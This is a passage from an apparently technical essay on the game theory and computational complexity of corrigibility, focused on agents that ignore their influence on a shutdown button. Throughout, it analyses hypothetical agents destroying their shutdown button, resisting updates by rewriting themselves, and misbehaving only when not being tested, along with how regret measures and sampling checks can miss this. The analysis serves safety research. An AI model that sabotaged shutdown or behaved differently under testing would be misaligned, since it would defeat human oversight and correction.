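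Climbing uphill on this function finds approximate solutions in polynomial time, even if the permitted regret shrinks as fast as $1/n$. In general games, finding solutions that precise is PPAD-hard. Exact solutions are probably still hard to find, however. *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs* (Ghosh and Hollender, 2024) proved that finding an exact solution is CLS-complete. CLS, short for continuous local search, contains the problems in both PPAD and PLS, the class of problems that step-by-step improvement must eventually solve. Researchers believe CLS is smaller than PPAD but still contains hard problems, and some of the cryptographic evidence that PPAD is hard also applies to CLS.

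Further restrictions don't seem to make an equilibrium easier to find. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, 2026) shows that finding an exact equilibrium is still CLS-complete when each member of a team makes one yes/no choice, payoffs depend only on pairs of members, and both members of a pair get the same payoff from it.

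A real payoff matrix would be symmetric only by coincidence. Adding a constant to a whole column doesn't change which actions the agent prefers, because it only compares actions within a column, but no choice of constants makes the full four-action game symmetric. If $N$ is not symmetric, gradient ascent is unsafe, because the gradient is $Nd + N^{\top}d$ and the second term rewards the agent for changing the channel.

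### Feedback that corrects itself

A more natural condition covers zero-sum games as a special case. A channel-ignoring problem is monotone if

$$(d - d')^{\top} N\, (d - d') \le 0$$

for every pair of policies. In words, moving from one policy to another never makes the move more attractive than it was before. Regret is then a convex function of the policy, shaped like a bowl with no false bottoms. It equals $\max_i (Nd)_i - d^{\top}Nd$; the first term is always convex, and monotonicity makes the second convex too. Standard methods find the bottom in polynomial time, and Kakutani's theorem guarantees that the regret there is zero. The algorithm that Anagnostides and colleagues use for a feedback strength just above 1 shows that such methods tolerate slight violations of the condition.

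Ordinary oversight tends to be monotone. If the agent makes paperclips more often, humans press the button more often, and making paperclips becomes less attractive. Tampering can reverse this feedback. In the melting game, moving probability from making paperclips to melting the button lowers $p$, which increases the advantage of melting over making paperclips, $2 - 6p$. Because of this feedback, the game has a solution in which the agent always melts the button.

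The original four-action game isn't monotone either, because each step from pressing the button towards destroying it makes an unpressed button more likely, which favours destroying it. Deleting both actions leaves a monotone game. In larger problems, designers could look for pairs of actions where each step from one towards the other favours going further, which takes one pass through the table. Any such pair shows that the problem isn't monotone, but finding none doesn't prove that it is.

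The four-action game has only one solution, but uniqueness by itself doesn't make a problem easy. Mehta showed that finding the unique symmetric equilibrium of a symmetric game is at least as hard as solving simple stochastic games, in which two players and chance take turns moving a token around a network. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm can solve these games was still a major open problem in January 2026.

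### Noise in the payoffs

Hard problems sometimes become easy after a small random change to their numbers. Smoothed analysis measures this effect by letting an adversary pick the worst problem, randomly perturbing it, and computing the average running time. It explained why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice even though it is very slow in the worst case.

Adding random noise to a game's payoffs does not make its equilibria easy to find. Boodaghians, Brakensiek and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria*, proved that finding an exact equilibrium remains PPAD-hard even if the noise has a constant size instead of shrinking as the game grows. They built their hard games around a random zero-sum game whose equilibria require players to randomize over many actions, both before and after the noise is added.

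Noise can still speed up slow algorithms. Attias, Dagan and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation*, divide the space of possible solutions into coarse cells, discard the cells that can't contain one, and split the rest. Noise makes it unlikely that many cells look promising without containing a solution. For a well-behaved function in $n$ dimensions, the average time to find a fixed point is

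$$2^{O(n)} \cdot \log(1/\varepsilon),$$

compared with $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(n)}$ for the worst case. Extra precision becomes cheap, but the time is still exponential in $n$, and the researchers show that this is unavoidable for algorithms that only evaluate the function. For games with two players the gain is small, since trying every set of actions already takes about $2^n$ attempts. So the method is promising for problems with few dimensions and high demands on precision, and does little for an agent with a thousand actions and a large channel.

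### Noise in the agent's choices

Designers can also make the agent itself noisy. Under logit choice, an action with score $s_a$ has probability

$$d_a = \frac{e^{s_a/T}}{\sum_i e^{s_i/T}},$$

where the temperature $T$ sets the amount of noise. At a very high temperature all actions are equally likely, and as $T$ approaches zero the agent nearly always takes a best response. A logit solution is a policy that is the logit response to the channel distribution it produces.

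In the four-action game, $p$ must equal the combined probability of the two actions that lead to a press, so at $T = 1$ the condition is

$$p = \frac{e^{5p} + e^{10(1-p)}}{e^{10p} + e^{5p} + e^{10(1-p)} + e^{9(1-p)}}.$$

The solution is $p \approx 0.473$. The agent makes 10 paperclips 44.9 percent of the time, destroys the button 26.5 percent, shuts down 26.2 percent, and presses the button itself 2.5 percent. An agent that picked its action at random would destroy the button less often, 25 percent of the time.

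| Temperature | $p$ | Destroys the button | Regret (share of range) | Repeated logit response settles? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.3% | 0.02% | no |
| 0.25 | 0.498 | 6.7% | 0.5% | no |
| 1 | 0.473 | 26.5% | 3.5% | no |
| 2 | 0.459 | 28.9% | 6.1% | yes, slowly |
| 8.7 | 0.477 | 26.1% | 8.3% | yes |

The last column covers the simplest way to compute a logit solution, which is to repeatedly replace the policy with the logit response to the channel distribution it produces. At $T = 1$, the press probability ends up swinging between about 4 and 72 percent. It starts to settle only at a temperature of about 1.9, where the agent destroys the button almost 29 percent of the time. Reducing that rate to one in a thousand would require a temperature of about 0.08, where the swings are much larger. Smaller steps would stop the swings, and with a yes/no button, binary search finds a logit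 solution at any temperature. But binary search could then also find the exact solution, so the noise is unnecessary.

For larger channels, Wang (2026), in *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points*, gives a general guarantee. The logit solution is unique, and repeated response converges to it from any starting point, if

$$T > \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \Pi N \Pi \rVert.$$

The matrix $\Pi$ removes changes that can't affect the agent's choice, such as adding the same amount to every score. The double bars stand for the most the remaining matrix can stretch a vector. Earlier proofs needed a temperature twice as high. In the four-action game the threshold is about 8.7 paperclips, nearly the whole payoff range. In larger games the threshold can grow in proportion to the number of actions, and at that temperature the agent chooses almost at random.

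Computing logit solutions can't be easy at low temperatures in general. A logit solution has a regret of at most $T \ln n$, so a fast method that worked at every temperature would also find approximate equilibria quickly, contrary to the hardness theorems. Making only one of the two players noisy isn't enough, because *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) proves that finding an equilibrium between a logit player and an exact maximizer is PPAD-hard. Forbidding concentrated strategies isn't enough either. *Smooth Nash Equilibria* (2023) shows that finding high-precision solutions is still PPAD-hard when strategies have to spread their probability over a constant share of the actions. Zero-sum games avoid some of these difficulties, because *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026)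 proves that they have exactly one logit solution at any positive temperature.

A compromise is to start at a high temperature and gradually lower it. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey showed that in almost all games, a single path of logit solutions leads from uniform randomness to one particular Nash equilibrium. *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent* (2021) follows this path by repeatedly lowering the temperature and solving again. In the melting game, the path leads to the safe mixture, because the logit solutions near the two unsafe equilibria appear only below a temperature of about 0.64 and are not on the path. In other games, following the path can require raising the temperature for a while before lowering it again, and the equilibrium it reaches is not guaranteed to be safe.

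Noise also makes the number of harmful actions matter, because logit choice gives each one some probability. If the agent in the four-action game had a thousand ways to destroy the button, each leaving it with 9 paperclips, at a temperature of 0.08 it would destroy the button 54 percent of the time instead of about 0.1 percent.

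## Agents that plan over many steps

Most agents act more than once, and people can press a shutdown button at any point along the way. The agent then chooses a policy that gives an action for every situation it might observe, and the channel is a history, such as a record of whether the button is down at each step. Taylor's definition for policies, from the discussion of *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, covers this case. A policy $\pi$ is a solution if no policy $\pi'$ has a higher value of

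$$v_\pi(\pi') = \sum_b P(B=b \mid \pi)\;\mathbb{E}\,[U(C) \mid do(B=b),\, \pi'].$$

Each $b$ is a complete history of the channel.

Planning over many steps is hard because there are so many possibilities. Ten on/off readings of a button have 1,024 possible histories. With four actions per step, there are about a million fixed action sequences. An agent that reacts to the readings can face 1,023 different situations, so it has up to $4^{1023}$ policies, a number with 616 digits. Methods that list actions or channel values, including the fast search for small channels, soon become useless.

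Some of this growth is avoidable. A button that stays down once someone presses it has only eleven histories in ten steps. A computer can also store one set of probabilities for each situation instead of listing whole policies. But the number of situations usually still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

### Planning against a fixed channel

In the one-step problem, an agent can find a best response to a given channel distribution in one pass through a table. Over many steps, finding a best response is a planning problem, even before the agent looks for a fixed point.

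An agent that can see the full state of the world faces a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that a computer can find the best policy in time polynomial in the number of states. But a world described by fifty yes/no facts has about $10^{15}$ states. Michael Littman proved in 1997 that planning can take exponential time when the input is a short description of such a world instead of a list of its states.

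Planning is harder when the agent can observe only part of the state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete, even if the number of steps is no larger than the number of states. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that the problem is undecidable if the number of steps has no limit, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

Ignoring a channel adds a hidden variable, because the calculation treats the channel's future as already fixed but unknown. Only the channel's own past is evidence about that future, since $do(B=b)$ cuts its links to everything else. The planner only needs to add the time of the press to the state for a button that stays down, but it may have to add the whole history for a richer channel, such as a user's changing opinions.

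Long horizons also make solutions harder to check. In the one-step problem, designers can easily compute the regret of any policy they find. Over many steps with partial observation, even checking a proposed solution is PSPACE-hard, because regret compares a policy with the best response. A designer with an imperfect planner can only show that the regret is at least some amount, since there may be a better policy that the planner didn't find.

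### The ten-step paperclip game

Taylor's own example shows how easy it is to miss a better policy. At each of ten steps, the agent can make a paperclip, press the button, destroy the button, or shut down permanently. The humans press the button once the agent has made eight paperclips, unless the agent has destroyed it. The agent can see whether the button is down. Utility is the number of paperclips if nobody ever presses the button, and the number of steps the agent spends shut down if someone does.

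Taylor proposed a policy that makes seven paperclips and then shuts down half the time, and makes eight and then shuts down the other half. The humans press the button only in the second case, so $p = 1/2$. With the button unpressed, the policy makes 7.5 paperclips on average. With it pressed, the agent spends three or two steps shut down, or 2.5 on average. The pseudo-utility is therefore

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 7.5 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2.5 = 5.$$

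Taylor believed this was the best response to a 50 percent chance of a press, but a better one appeared in the comments. The agent can make eight paperclips and then look at the button. If the button is down, the agent shuts down for the last two steps. Otherwise, it makes two more paperclips. This earns $\tfrac12 \cdot 10 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2 = 6$, so the proposed policy has a regret of 10 percent of the payoff range.

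To find the true solution, let $p$ be the probability that a press comes after step eight.

| Policy | Utility if unpressed | Utility if pressed | Pseudo-utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 0 | 10 | $10p$ |
| Make $n$ paperclips ($n \le 8$), then shut down | $n$ | $10-n$ | $10p + (1-2p)n$ |
| Make 9, but shut down if pressed | 9 | 2 | $9-7p$ |
| Make 10, but shut down if pressed | 10 | 2 | $10-8p$ |
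| Destroy the button, then make 9, but shut down if pressed | 9 | 2 | $9-7p$ |

The agent never presses the button in a best response, because with the channel fixed, pressing it only wastes a step. When $p$ is below $5/9$, the best policy is to make 10 paperclips unless someone presses the button. The humans then always press it, which makes $p = 1$. When $p$ is above $5/9$, the best policy is to shut down at once, which makes $p = 0$. The only consistent value is $p = 5/9$, where both policies score $50/9$, or about 5.56, and every other policy scores less. So the agent must aim for 10 paperclips with probability $5/9$ and shut down at once with probability $4/9$.

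Its real utility is much lower. When it aims for 10, the humans press the button after the eighth paperclip, and the agent gets 2 for the last two steps. When it shuts down at once, nobody presses the button, so it gets 0. It aims for 10 with probability $\tfrac59$, so its average is $\tfrac59 \cdot 2 = \tfrac{10}{9}$. The policy Taylor first proposed would have a real utility of 4.5, and an ordinary maximizer could get 9.

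The longer game also weakens the bound on sabotage. At $p = 5/9$, destroying the button first scores $4/9$ less than the best response. This is also the dominance margin if presses can come only after step eight. But the margin has to hold for every channel history, including a press after step one. A mixture that shuts down at once with probability $w$ and otherwise aims for 10 paperclips beats sabotage by $1-10w$ if nobody presses the button, but only by $w$ if the press comes after step one. The best choice is $w = 1/11$, which gives a margin of $1/11$ of a paperclip. A regret of 1 percent is a tenth of a paperclip, which is more than the margin, so the bound no longer limits sabotage at all.

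### Updating on evidence about the channel

An agent following this solution can make seven paperclips, know that the eighth will lead to a press, and make it anyway. Designers would probably prefer an agent that updates its estimate of the channel as it acts. Taylor looked for rules that would stop the agent from making more paperclips after a press but found none that was reflectively stable, meaning that an agent using one would want to replace it.

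The ten-step game shows where the instability comes from. Suppose the agent starts with the solution above but recalculates the probability of a press after each step. After making one paperclip, it can infer that it is not on the branch where it shuts down at once, so it must be aiming for 10. A press is then certain, and its best response is to shut down immediately.

But at the start, the agent treats the channel as independent of its actions. By that estimate, making one paperclip and then shutting down scores only $49/9$, because the paperclip doesn't make a press more likely. The agent therefore expects to lose $1/9$ if it later changes its estimate. If rewriting itself would lower its score by less than that, it will make its later self keep the original estimate.

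Taylor and Olah's rule avoids this conflict by fixing the channel distribution at the start and updating it only on the channel's own past, so the later agent agrees with the earlier one. But an agent that follows the rule ignores warning signs, as in the coin-flip game.

### Agents that forget or have copies

A single agent can face a fixed-point problem even without a channel. If it forgets what it did earlier, or if several copies of it run at once, it has to make the same decision in several places. The best choice in one place then depends on its policy in the others.

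Safety testing can create this situation on purpose. In an example adapted from Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, an agent cannot tell a test from real deployment. It gets 10 for misbehaving in deployment, 1 for behaving well there, and 0 if it misbehaves in a test. The overseer tests it with probability $4/5$ and, if it passes, tests it again with the same probability before deploying it. If the agent behaves well with probability $g$, its expected utility is

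$$(10-9g)\,(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g^2).$$

This is largest at $g \approx 0.55$, where it is about 2.43. But always misbehaving is also an equilibrium, with a utility of 2. If the agent expects to misbehave everywhere else, behaving well once lowers its utility, because it will probably fail the next test.

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that such equilibria are the points that pass a first-order test for a maximum, which makes them easier to find than the best policy. An agent that forgets nothing can find its best policy in time polynomial in the size of its decision tree. For a forgetful agent this is NP-hard, even if the tree has a depth of three and the agent can never tell its decisions apart.

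Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, summarized how the difficulty depends on precision.

| Task for one forgetful agent | Exponentially small error | Inverse-polynomial error |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether some policy reaches a given utility | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Find an equilibrium against changing one decision once | CLS-complete | polynomial time |
| Find an equilibrium against changing every decision in the same situation | PLS-complete | polynomial time |

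The entries in the last row apply when the number of actions in each situation is fixed. The first task stays NP-complete even if the permitted error is a constant below one eighth of the payoff range.

A forgetful agent's equilibria are easier to find than a channel-ignoring agent's because the forgetful agent's copies all have the same interests, while the two copies in Taylor and Olah's rule can have opposing interests. When Tewolde and colleagues added more players, finding an equilibrium in which no player gains from a single deviation became PPAD-complete, as it is in ordinary games.

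In practice, equilibrium search works well on large problems. The 2026 study compared algorithms on 61 decision problems, some with decision trees of millions of nodes. A commercial solver that guarantees the best policy finished only 28 percent of the problems within its limits. The most reliable version of regret matching, which favours actions that would have done better so far, converged on 90 percent. Wherever the main results included a known optimum, the simpler methods found it. But Tewolde and colleagues constructed cases in which all of these simpler methods settle on an equilibrium arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

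How hard it is to solve a game with forgetful players depends on what they forget. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) extends the largest class of these games known to have polynomial-time solutions, which is based on players who forget only their own past actions. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* that restoring an agent's memory can increase its utility by an arbitrarily large amount.

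Forgetting can leave a channel-ignoring agent with no solution. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde and colleagues describe a penalty taker who must choose left or right twice, forgets the first choice, and succeeds only if the two agree. Suppose an agent in this position earns 1 if its choices agree and the channel shows the opposite direction, and the channel shows its second choice. If the channel is equally likely to show left or right, the best responses are "left twice" and "right twice", since independent coin tosses might disagree. But under either policy, the channel is certain to show the direction the agent chooses, so the other policy becomes the best response. If the agent could remember one coin toss and use it for both choices, mixing the two policies equally would be a solution. The existence proof based on Kakutani's theorem therefore needs an agent that can randomize over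 whole policies.

### Reflective oracles

Planning agents may also have to predict programs that predict them. Simulation doesn't work, because two programs that simulate each other never finish. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) replaces simulation with an oracle, an idealized device that programs can query. Given a program $M$ and a number $p$, the oracle returns 1 if $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, and 0 if the probability is less than $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random. $M$ can query the same oracle, including about itself.

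The oracle can avoid a paradox by answering randomly in some cases where a machine queries it about the machine's own output. Suppose $M$ queries the oracle on whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answers 1, $M$ always outputs 0, so the answer is wrong. Always answering 0 fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers 1 half the time, $M$ outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and random answers are allowed at that probability.

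The shutdown game contains the same paradox, even if the agent can only shut down or make 10 paperclips. A program $E$ runs the agent once to see whether the humans press the button, then outputs 1 if making paperclips is better with the button in that state and 0 if shutting down is better. The agent makes paperclips if the oracle answers that $E$ outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. But when the agent makes paperclips, the humans press the button and $E$ outputs 0, and when the agent shuts down, $E$ outputs 1. Either answer would be wrong if the oracle always gave it, so the oracle must answer at random and the agent makes paperclips half the time, which is Taylor and Olah's solution.

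Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents built in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for each equilibrium, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it. They also showed how to build a game whose equilibria give a reflective oracle's answers to any finite set of questions, if the programs ask only questions from the set and each asks at most $k$ times. For each question, one player chooses between the answers 1 and 0. The payoff is the probability that $M$ outputs 1 for answering 1, and $p$ for answering 0, so in equilibrium the player gives a correct answer. Another $k$ players copy this player's probabilities so that repeated questions get independent answers, and $k$ more ensure that the copies match. With $n$ questions the game has $n(2k+1)$ players, or three for the paradoxical program.

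We can therefore use an equilibrium solver to build a finite reflective oracle, and use such an oracle to find equilibria. The oracle makes it easier to describe agents that reason about each other, but it doesn't make their equilibria easier to compute.

### What is computable in the limit

No program can compute an oracle that answers every such question. In 2016, Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that one is limit-computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that converge to each correct answer. The program doesn't have to output how close its current guess is, so a user can't tell when to stop.

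Reflective oracles address the grain of truth problem, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. An agent can learn to predict other agents if its initial beliefs give some probability to what they actually do. But the best response to a list of policies is usually a policy that isn't on the list, and adding it creates a new best response (Future of Humanity Institute, 2016). Reflective oracles provide a class of policies that contains every computable policy as well as the best responses to policies in the class.

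*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) points out that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supplies one. It also proves that some limit-computable agents work in any computable game, even if they don't know its rules. These agents use Thompson sampling, which means they pick a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs and act as if it were true. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that each agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response approaches 1 over time.

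The theorem shows that agents reasoning about each other can reach consistent beliefs. It gives no rate of convergence, so it doesn't guarantee that they will do so before a deadline, and it doesn't conflict with the hardness of finding equilibria.

### Checking behaviour over a finite horizon

Designers could instead check directly whether an agent ever misbehaves, but Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proved that no algorithm can do this for every agent and environment. For any program, one can build an agent that runs it and disables its own shutdown button if the program finishes. An algorithm that could always tell whether such an agent misbehaves could also tell whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible. As with unlimited planning, the result rules out only a method that works in every case, so designers can still prove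 that a particular agent is safe.

A limit on the number of steps makes the task much easier. Nayebi gives a polynomial-time method that repeatedly simulates the agent for a fixed number of steps and estimates how often it misbehaves. The paper defines "safe" as never misbehaving within that limit, but the method accepts any agent whose estimated rate of misbehavior is below one quarter, so it would usually pass an agent that misbehaves in a tenth of its runs. No efficient sampling method is likely to establish that an agent never misbehaves. An agent could guess a solution to a logical formula at random and misbehave only if the guess is right. Showing that this agent never misbehaves would mean showing that the formula has no solution.

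Sampling can still rule out common failures. If an agent misbehaves in at least one run in a thousand, about 3,000 independent runs will reveal this with 95 percent confidence, provided the agent can't tell that it is in a test. Sampling takes far less computation than calculating regret, because it requires only running the agent's policy, not finding the best one. But it measures only how the agent behaves in the tested situations, not what the agent would gain by tampering in others.

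Nayebi also proposes an agent with five separate goals, weighted so that deferring to humans and preserving the switch outweigh the task. This design needs no fixed point, and the probability of failure is at most proportional to the errors in training and planning. But the bound grows quickly with the number of rounds $T$, because it contains the factor

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{-t},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount, the weight of each round's reward relative to the one before. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this factor is about 17 for ten rounds and about 340,000 for a hundred. An agent that discounts the future loses little by misbehaving late, so even a very small overall error is compatible with frequent misbehaviour near the end.

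## What learning agents converge to

Designers usually let an agent adjust its policy over many rounds of training and then deploy the result, rather than computing a solution and installing it. In the four-action game, an agent trained by repeated best response alternates forever between making 10 paperclips and shutting down. It never destroys the button, because that is never a best response.

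An agent can therefore stay safe without ever finding a solution. In the melting game, however, the same procedure can settle on an exact solution that always destroys the button. Whether training converges doesn't determine whether the agent is safe, and both depend on the learning rule.

### Dropping sabotage without settling

A common learning rule, called exponential weights, shifts probability gradually towards actions that score well. If $d_t$ is the policy in round $t$, the next policy is

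$$d_{t+1}(i) \propto d_t(i)\, e^{\eta (N d_t)_i},$$

where $(N d_t)_i$ is the pseudo-utility of action $i$ and $\eta$ is the step size. An action's probability thus depends only on its total score so far, if all actions start out equally likely.

In the four-action game, destroying the button has a dominance margin of half a paperclip. After $t$ rounds, its total score is therefore at least $t/2$ below the total for at least one other action. Its probability is at most

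$$e^{-\eta t/2}.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, this falls below one in a thousand after 139 rounds. The argument holds even if the policy never converges, which happens when the steps are large. At $\eta = 1$, the probability $p$ of a press can swing between 0.7 and 99.3 percent forever. Every policy in this cycle has a regret of about 98 percent, but the agent still stops destroying the button.

The average of $p$ over the cycle is exactly one half, as in the solution. In each round, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of making paperclips to the probability of shutting down changes by $10\eta(1-2p)$. If this logarithm stays within fixed limits, its changes must average to zero over time, so $p$ must average one half. Someone who looked only at how often the agent took each action would wrongly conclude that it had found the solution.

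### Low regret over many rounds

Learning theorists usually judge a rule by its external regret, which is how much more the learner would have earned by repeating the best single action every round. A no-regret rule drives this amount, averaged over rounds, to zero or below. As *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains, players who all use such rules reach a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution of play in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action.

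This condition is much weaker than Nash equilibrium. Suppose an agent in the four-action game alternates between destroying the button, which gets it 9, and pressing the button before shutting down, which gets it 5. Its average is 7. With the same button states, always shutting down and always making 10 paperclips would each have averaged 5. The agent has no external regret, even though it uses only the two actions that are never best responses. It would still have none if it destroyed the button in five rounds out of six.

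The agent does well by this measure because its action in each round suits the button state that its own policy produces, while a fixed action can't suit both states. External regret therefore doesn't detect the kind of influence that Taylor and Olah wanted the agent to ignore.

Game theorists have known of this weakness since at least 2012, when *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* showed that a coarse correlated equilibrium may use only strictly dominated actions, meaning actions that do worse than some alternative no matter what the other players do. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) constructed learning rules under which every player takes a dominated action in every round, even though average external regret vanishes at the fastest possible rate. They chose those rules adversarially, so the result doesn't suggest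 that ordinary rules behave this way. Exponential weights, for example, would abandon the dominated actions.

Swap regret is a stricter measure that also counts what the learner would have gained by following a rule such as "whenever I destroyed the button, make 10 paperclips instead". The alternating agent would gain 1 paperclip from that swap and 5 from replacing each press with an immediate shutdown, so its average swap regret is 3. If swap regret goes to zero, play approaches a correlated equilibrium, which never includes strictly dominated actions. The dominance-margin bound then applies to the average over rounds, with swap regret in place of regret.

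Reaching low swap regret takes more training when there are many actions. Piliouras and colleagues note that newer methods avoid the usual polynomial dependence on the number of actions, but the number of rounds they need grows exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted swap regret.

### One agent in both roles

A single agent can't follow a correlated equilibrium that gives its two copies different advice. Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2013), in *Exchangeable Equilibria, Part I*, describe what is left when the players are identical copies. The copies may both respond to some hidden variable, such as the weather, but given its value they must draw their actions independently from the same distribution. Their joint distribution then has the form

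$$\sum_k \lambda_k\, x_k x_k^{\top},$$

where $x_k$ is the policy for the $k$th value of the hidden variable and $\lambda_k$ is that value's probability. A correlated equilibrium of this form is called exchangeable. For a learning agent, the hidden variable can be the round of training, and each $x_k$ is the policy in one round.

With only two actions, as in the shutdown game, every exchangeable equilibrium is a mixture of symmetric Nash equilibria, which makes learning easier to interpret. If the agent makes paperclips with probability $p$ and otherwise shuts down, its pseudo-utility, $20p(1-p)$, reaches its maximum of 5 only at the exact solution, $p = 1/2$. Over any series of rounds, one of the two fixed actions averages at least 5, so an agent with no external regret must play close to $p = 1/2$ in almost every round. Exponential weights achieves no external regret if its steps shrink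 at a suitable rate, but the swinging learner does not because its steps are too large.

With more actions, an exchangeable equilibrium need not be a mixture of Nash equilibria. Stein and colleagues show that some of these equilibria give higher utility than any symmetric Nash equilibrium. An agent can then have no swap regret over all of training even though the policies it uses in individual rounds are not solutions.

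Averaging the policies doesn't fix this in general, because even an average of exact solutions may not be a solution. In the melting game, an equal mixture of the safe solution and always destroying the button has a regret of about 9 percent of the payoff range. Zero-sum games are an exception. *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* (MacQueen, 2023) shows that in these games, if no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by committing to a fixed action, the players' average strategies form a Nash equilibrium to within $2\varepsilon$.

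Play can also be very irregular even when its averages look good. Piliouras and colleagues describe games with six players, each with two actions, in which swap regret vanishes and the average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium while actual play stays chaotic. This happens only from specially matched starting points. In their simulations, a small disturbance pushed play into one of several repeating cycles, depending on the disturbance. Designers who deploy the policy from the last round of training would want to check that policy itself, since it may differ greatly from the average.

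### Theorems against convergence

A learning rule is uncoupled if each player sees everyone's strategies but only its own payoffs. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved that no smooth uncoupled rule leads to a stable Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games that have only one equilibrium.

One of their proofs uses a game in which three players each choose between two actions, and each wants to differ from the next player. In equilibrium, each player chooses each action with probability one half. Slightly changing the third player's payoffs moves the first player's equilibrium probability away from one half but leaves the other two unchanged. A rule that works in the changed game must keep the first player at this new probability when the other two play one half. The first player can't see the third player's payoffs, so the rule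 must do the same in the original game, where it then doesn't move the first player directly back to one half. The same is true of the other two players, and a short calculation shows that the equilibrium therefore can't be stable.

This theorem doesn't apply directly to channel-ignoring maximization. The table $N$ gives the payoffs of both copies of the agent, so a learner that knows its own payoffs also knows the other copy's. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules can succeed in special families of games where one player's payoffs reveal the other's.

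In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) studied rules that can use all the payoffs but must be continuous, deterministic and without memory of earlier rounds. They showed that in one game for two players with three actions each, whose equilibria form a closed loop, no such rule can lead every starting point to the loop without also having other recurring behaviour. A rule that did so would have to shrink the space of all strategy pairs, which has no holes, onto a shape with a hole, and this is topologically impossible. The result also holds for approximate equilibria with an error of up to about 9 percent of the payoff range.

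Their game is symmetric, so its payoff table also describes a channel-ignoring problem. But the players use the same strategy at only two points on the loop, one where both always take the first action and one where both always take the second. The channel-ignoring problem therefore has no such loop, and without it there is no topological obstacle. So this proof gives no reason to think that a single agent can't learn a solution.

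Computational difficulty is a more serious obstacle. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that almost all games have a convergent rule, which is to pick an equilibrium and move straight towards it. But computing even the first step requires knowing where the equilibrium is, because a program that quickly computed the step's direction could be used to find the equilibrium quickly by searching along that line.

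They conjecture that if a rule always converges and each of its steps is fast to compute, even if it takes exponentially many steps, then every problem in PPAD is easy. They proved a weaker version, which also assumes a score that is fast to compute and improves with every step until the players reach equilibrium. Under these assumptions, PPAD would equal CLS, which researchers doubt.

This proof also applies to a single agent, since channel-ignoring maximization is PPAD-complete too. Unless the two classes are equal, no general training method has a quickly computed measure of progress that rises at every step until the agent reaches a solution. Such a method may still exist for a particular problem, such as the choice between shutting down and making paperclips.

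### Rewards that depend on the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) is the closest study of actual learning agents. It examines environments that react to an agent's policy as well as to its actions. One of its examples is a self-driving car. In an early trial, careful driving may reduce accidents without making journeys much longer. But once other drivers learn that these cars never take risks, they start cutting them off, and the careful policy becomes slower and less safe than it was in the trial. People also adapt to recommendation systems, as when a user skips a cat video for fear of being shown only cat videos afterwards.

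Bell and colleagues studied value-based learners, which keep an estimate of the reward for each action and update it from experience. They proved that if the estimates become accurate and the learner eventually takes the action with the highest estimate, it can converge only to a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action it uses has the highest expected reward given that policy. If some other action were better, the learner's estimates would eventually reflect that, and it would switch to that action.

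The name "Newcomblike" comes from a puzzle in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the agent to leave a second, smaller prize behind. In the version that Bell and colleagues use, a full box holds 10 and the smaller prize is 5. Always leaving the smaller prize earns 10. But whatever the prediction, taking both earns 5 more, so taking both is the only ratifiable policy, even though it earns only 5. Value-based learners can't converge to the policy that earns 10.

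For channel-ignoring maximization, designers want this limitation. If the prediction is the channel, a ratifiable policy is exactly a solution as defined in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. So if people decide whether to press the button by studying the agent's general policy, an ordinary value-based learner already ignores its influence on them. If they instead respond to the particular action it takes, it learns to exploit that influence. In the four-action game, it would learn to destroy the button.

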